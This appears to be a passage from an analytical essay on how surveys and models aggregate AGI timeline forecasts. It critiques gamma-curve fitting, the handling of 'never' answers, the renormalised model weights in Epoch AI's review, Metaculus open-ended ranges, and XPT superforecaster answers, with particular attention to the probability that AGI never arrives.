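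A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale. It has at most one peak, and its cumulative probability always approaches 100% over time. Averaging the respondents' curves (a linear pool) preserves the disagreement between them, so someone who expects a very long wait still contributes with full weight to the late tail of the group's forecast. But if she divides her own probability between two scenarios, such as AI needing a new paradigm or not, her fitted curve can't show two peaks or a chance that AI never arrives.

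Suppose a respondent holds the running example's forecast, with q at 50%, and gives her probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. The gamma curve that fits them best by squared error has a shape of about 0.46 and a scale of 78 years. These illustrative figures compare the curve with her forecast.

| Years from January 2027 | Her forecast | Fitted gamma curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 31% |
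| 10 | 42% | 42% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% |
| 40 | 71% | 72% |
| 73 | 83% | 85% |
| 200 | 92% | 98% |
| Ever | 92.5% | 100% |

The curve matches all three of her answers to within about a percentage point, and its median is only a year too late. But it reduces her 7.5% chance of no arrival to zero and brings the 90th percentile forward from 140 years to 98. Because a gamma curve that rises so slowly at the end has to rise steeply at the start, it also gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in the first year, which she considers almost impossible.

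Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had given transformative AI "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the last two figures and ignored the first. The curve reached 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. Karnofsky's wording doesn't strictly rule this out, but the curve is an odd reading of it, and Epoch warned that it would miss important parts of his view.

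The same review used gamma curves for Samotsvety's forecasts. David Atkinson, who updated that part of the review, fitted a curve to each person's forecast and combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds, which moved the 90% date from 2164 to 2104. Samotsvety had applied the same pooling rule to its members' stated probabilities for 2100 and got 82%, whereas the fitted curves give 89%. Curve fitting therefore cut the probability of no arrival by 2100 from 18% to 11%. Part of the reason must be that gamma curves rise towards 100%, which removed the ceiling of 80 to 90% in two people's forecasts.

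### Respondents who answered "never"

When respondents to the AI Impacts survey wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues replaced the answer with 100 million years. They report that the exact number made no difference. This makes sense, because a fitted curve that reaches 50% within a few decades is practically at 100% after 100 million years. If a respondent says the probability of AGI will never reach 90%, her curve is therefore about ten points too high at that date and implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

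Curve fitting can distort finite answers in the same way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method counts this as an error of only ten percentage points, even though the chance of a longer wait has fallen from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski recommends measuring errors in a way that penalises false certainty, or using flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's answers.

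Few respondents seem to have answered "never". For the full automation of labour, the average answer to the 90% question was about 1.01 million years. If each "never" was counted as 100 million years, about 1% of respondents gave that answer. But this is a poor estimate of how many had doubts, because the half who answered with probabilities gave none for dates more than 50 years away.

Adamczewski also found that the choice of curve barely changes the group's overall forecast. This is good evidence that the survey's medians don't depend on the gamma distribution, but weaker evidence about the tail, because the dates in his summary stop at 80% and a few points of probability on no arrival would show up only above that level.

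### One survey with medians of 2047 and 2116

Grace and colleagues asked about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say the gap exists because the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording contradicts this, because the instructions for both questions were to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have ignored this instruction. The questions also differ in that respondents had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated before they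 estimated when all occupations would be automated.

Respondents to the question about tasks also had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, but the question about occupations had no such condition. The assumption rules out most ways AI could be prevented from arriving. Any chance of no arrival in the task forecast must therefore come mainly from technical obstacles, while the occupation forecast can also include war and catastrophe.

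The form of the question also affected the answers. For the first milestone, the combined median wait was 17 years among people who gave years and 34 years among those who gave probabilities. If both groups used the running example's branch curves, those waits would imply values of q of 55% and 78%. AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms at random, so this 23-point difference in apparent doubt about current methods came from the wording.

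Adamczewski's histograms look more like a disagreement between branches. One cluster of respondents puts the probability of all occupations being automated by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and another puts it near 100%. Averaging all the curves gives weight to the doubtful cluster, so the combined probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's preferred summary merges the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median probability at each date, which gives 80% by 2103. The merging accounts for some of the difference. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and it is worse for studying the late tail because it ignores how sceptical the sceptical half are.

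The latest edition is a 2024 survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Weights that have to add up to 100%

Epoch AI's review also combined five quantitative models. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. Epoch scaled each person's ratings to total 100%, averaged them and used the averages to weight the models' arrival curves. It justified this with the law of total probability, so the calculation extends the two-branch formula to five branches.

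The formula requires the branches to cover every possibility. Suppose a staff member thinks one model has a 30% chance of being right, a second has a 20% chance, and there is a 50% chance that both are wrong. Scaling the two models' weights to sum to 100% makes them 60% and 40%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 under the first model and a 20% chance under the second, her forecast becomes 56%.

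Her actual beliefs imply a probability of 28% plus half of whatever chance she would give AGI if both models were wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. Scaling her probabilities gives the right answer only if that chance is also 56%, which amounts to assuming that an unlisted possibility behaves like the average of the listed ones. Someone who suspects that AGI needs an idea nobody has had would probably reject that assumption.

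Epoch published only the scaled ratings, so readers can't tell how much probability each person had left over. There may have been none, since two models can both be roughly right and a person's ratings could then add up to more than 100%.

Ajeya Cotra left more room for error in her biological-anchors model. She put 90% of the weight on her estimates of how much computing power AGI would need and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. But according to Epoch AI, the model ignores new paradigms. The 10% covers the possibility that AGI needs far more computing power, not that it needs a new idea. Cotra expected other approaches to make AGI arrive sooner in the long run, because researchers would have had decades to find a route that didn't depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

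Epoch's combined forecast implicitly includes scenarios in which AGI needs new insights. Three of its five models rely more on historical patterns than on current AI trends: Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, a model based on past changes in economic growth, and a model that counts insights. Epoch thinks the long tails of these three models most likely correspond to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

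Together these three models received 47% of the weight. If we read that as q, it is close to Demis Hassabis's even odds. Their average probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, compared with 79% for the other two models, and they account for about three-quarters of the combined probability that falls after 2100. Individual staff members gave the three models anywhere from 16% to 79% of the weight. With the same models, the 16% weight would imply about a 68% chance of AGI by 2100, and the 79% weight about 33%.

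The insight-counting model addresses the question most directly. Its creators estimated what share of the necessary discoveries researchers had already made, then assumed the rest would come at the same steady pace as since 1945. They counted only discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s. The model puts the probability of AGI by 2100 at 15%. Epoch's staff gave it 3% of the weight. According to the review, assuming a steady pace could be too optimistic if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or too pessimistic if more researchers are now looking for new ones.

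Epoch treated forecasts by people differently. Staff rated how well calibrated each source was, and Epoch pooled the forecasts with a weighted geometric mean of odds, in which Samotsvety received 40% of the weight. This gave an 88% chance of AGI by 2100, leaving 12% for arrival after 2100 or never. A weighted average of probabilities that used Samotsvety's own 81% would have left 18%. Epoch's method therefore made the late tail a third smaller. About half of that reduction came from replacing Samotsvety's 81% with a fitted value of 89%, and the rest came from pooling odds instead of probabilities.

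### Probability beyond the last date

A Metaculus date question covers a fixed range of dates. If the upper end is open, forecasters can place probability beyond it. This is better than forcing every curve to reach 100% by the last date, but the probability beyond that date covers both later arrival and no arrival. Averaging the forecasters' curves preserves this combined probability, while taking medians would shrink it if only a minority of forecasters put a lot of probability there.

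In October 2022, Epoch recorded the Metaculus forecast for AGI, to which 314 people had contributed. The running example's branches reproduce that forecast surprisingly well if they start from that date and q is 53%.

| | Metaculus, October 2022 | Running example with q at 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2030 | 29% | 30% |
| Arrival by 2050 | 63% | 61% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 83% | 83% |
| Median | 2039 | 2038 |
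| 90th percentile | 2193 | 2177 |

As with Ord's curve, the match shows only that the forecast could contain a large insight branch. A group of confident optimists and confident pessimists could produce the same curve, and so could a group worried about war. Epoch also filled gaps in its tables with gamma curves, so some of the Metaculus figures may be interpolations. The forecast is long out of date, since newer Metaculus medians are in the early 2030s or sooner.

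### Two answers from the same forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. It asked them about AGI directly and about trends used as inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model but kept Cotra's estimates of how much computing power transformative AI would need.

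The superforecasters expected slower growth in computing power than Cotra did. They predicted that its price would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5 years for both. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance that enough computing power will be affordable by 2070 and about 60% by 2100. One of the institute's two posts puts the resulting median at around 2080 and the other at around 2090. A straight line between the 2070 and 2100 figures reaches 50% in 2088, which fits the later date better.

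Asked directly after the tournament, the superforecasters were far more sceptical. They gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. They gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then, which was defined as AI that brings about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

The gap may reflect more than q. Hadshar considers it unlikely that the forecasters would accept the model's assumptions, and they may have doubted its estimates of computing power as much as the sufficiency of current methods. People can also expect AGI without expecting 15% growth. If only q mattered, the model's 35% described the sufficiency branch, and the insight branch had no chance of producing AGI by 2070, then 13% would imply a q of 63% and 3.75% would imply 89%. Any chance of an early insight would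 push these values higher.

The XPT teams' written arguments suggest that their forecasts reflect several concerns. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar lists the possibility that scaling stops working and new breakthroughs are needed, along with shortages of training data, wars, recessions, deliberate slowdowns and catastrophes. Nobody assigned probabilities to these reasons, so we can't tell how much the possible need for new breakthroughs affected the forecasts.

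The direct answers were not very consistent either. The superforecasters' median chance of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Some of the inputs also soon proved wrong. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but one had already cost more by 2023.

A third question in the tournament asked for the years in which the chance of an advanced AI system would reach 5%, 50% and 95%. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. Anyone who thought there was more than a 5% chance of such a system never arriving had no year to give for the 95% mark. The same group gave a 25% chance that Nick Bostrom would not have affirmed the existence of AGI by 2100. His affirmation may be a higher standard, but part of the difference could come from asking for a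 date instead of a probability. Asking first whether such a system will ever arrive, and then when, would avoid the problem.

### Choosing whose forecasts to mix

Toby Ord suggests mixing the 2023 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil with equal weights, which are easy to see and change. This linear pool avoids most of these losses because it keeps each person's late tail and any chance of no arrival. *Broad Timelines* notes that Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier, so a mixture made today would need updated curves.

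The result then depends heavily on the choice of experts. Suppose three people accept the running example's branches and put q at 10%, 20% and 50%. Their mixture has a q of 27% and a post-2100 mass of 9%. Adding a fourth person who is certain that AGI needs a new paradigm, as Yann LeCun nearly is about language models, raises q to 45% and the post-2100 mass to 15%. These figures are illustrative, but the three experts in Ord's mixture all work on forecasting AI. People who expect current methods to fail may be less likely to publish a full timeline distribution, and a mixture can't include their doubts without one.
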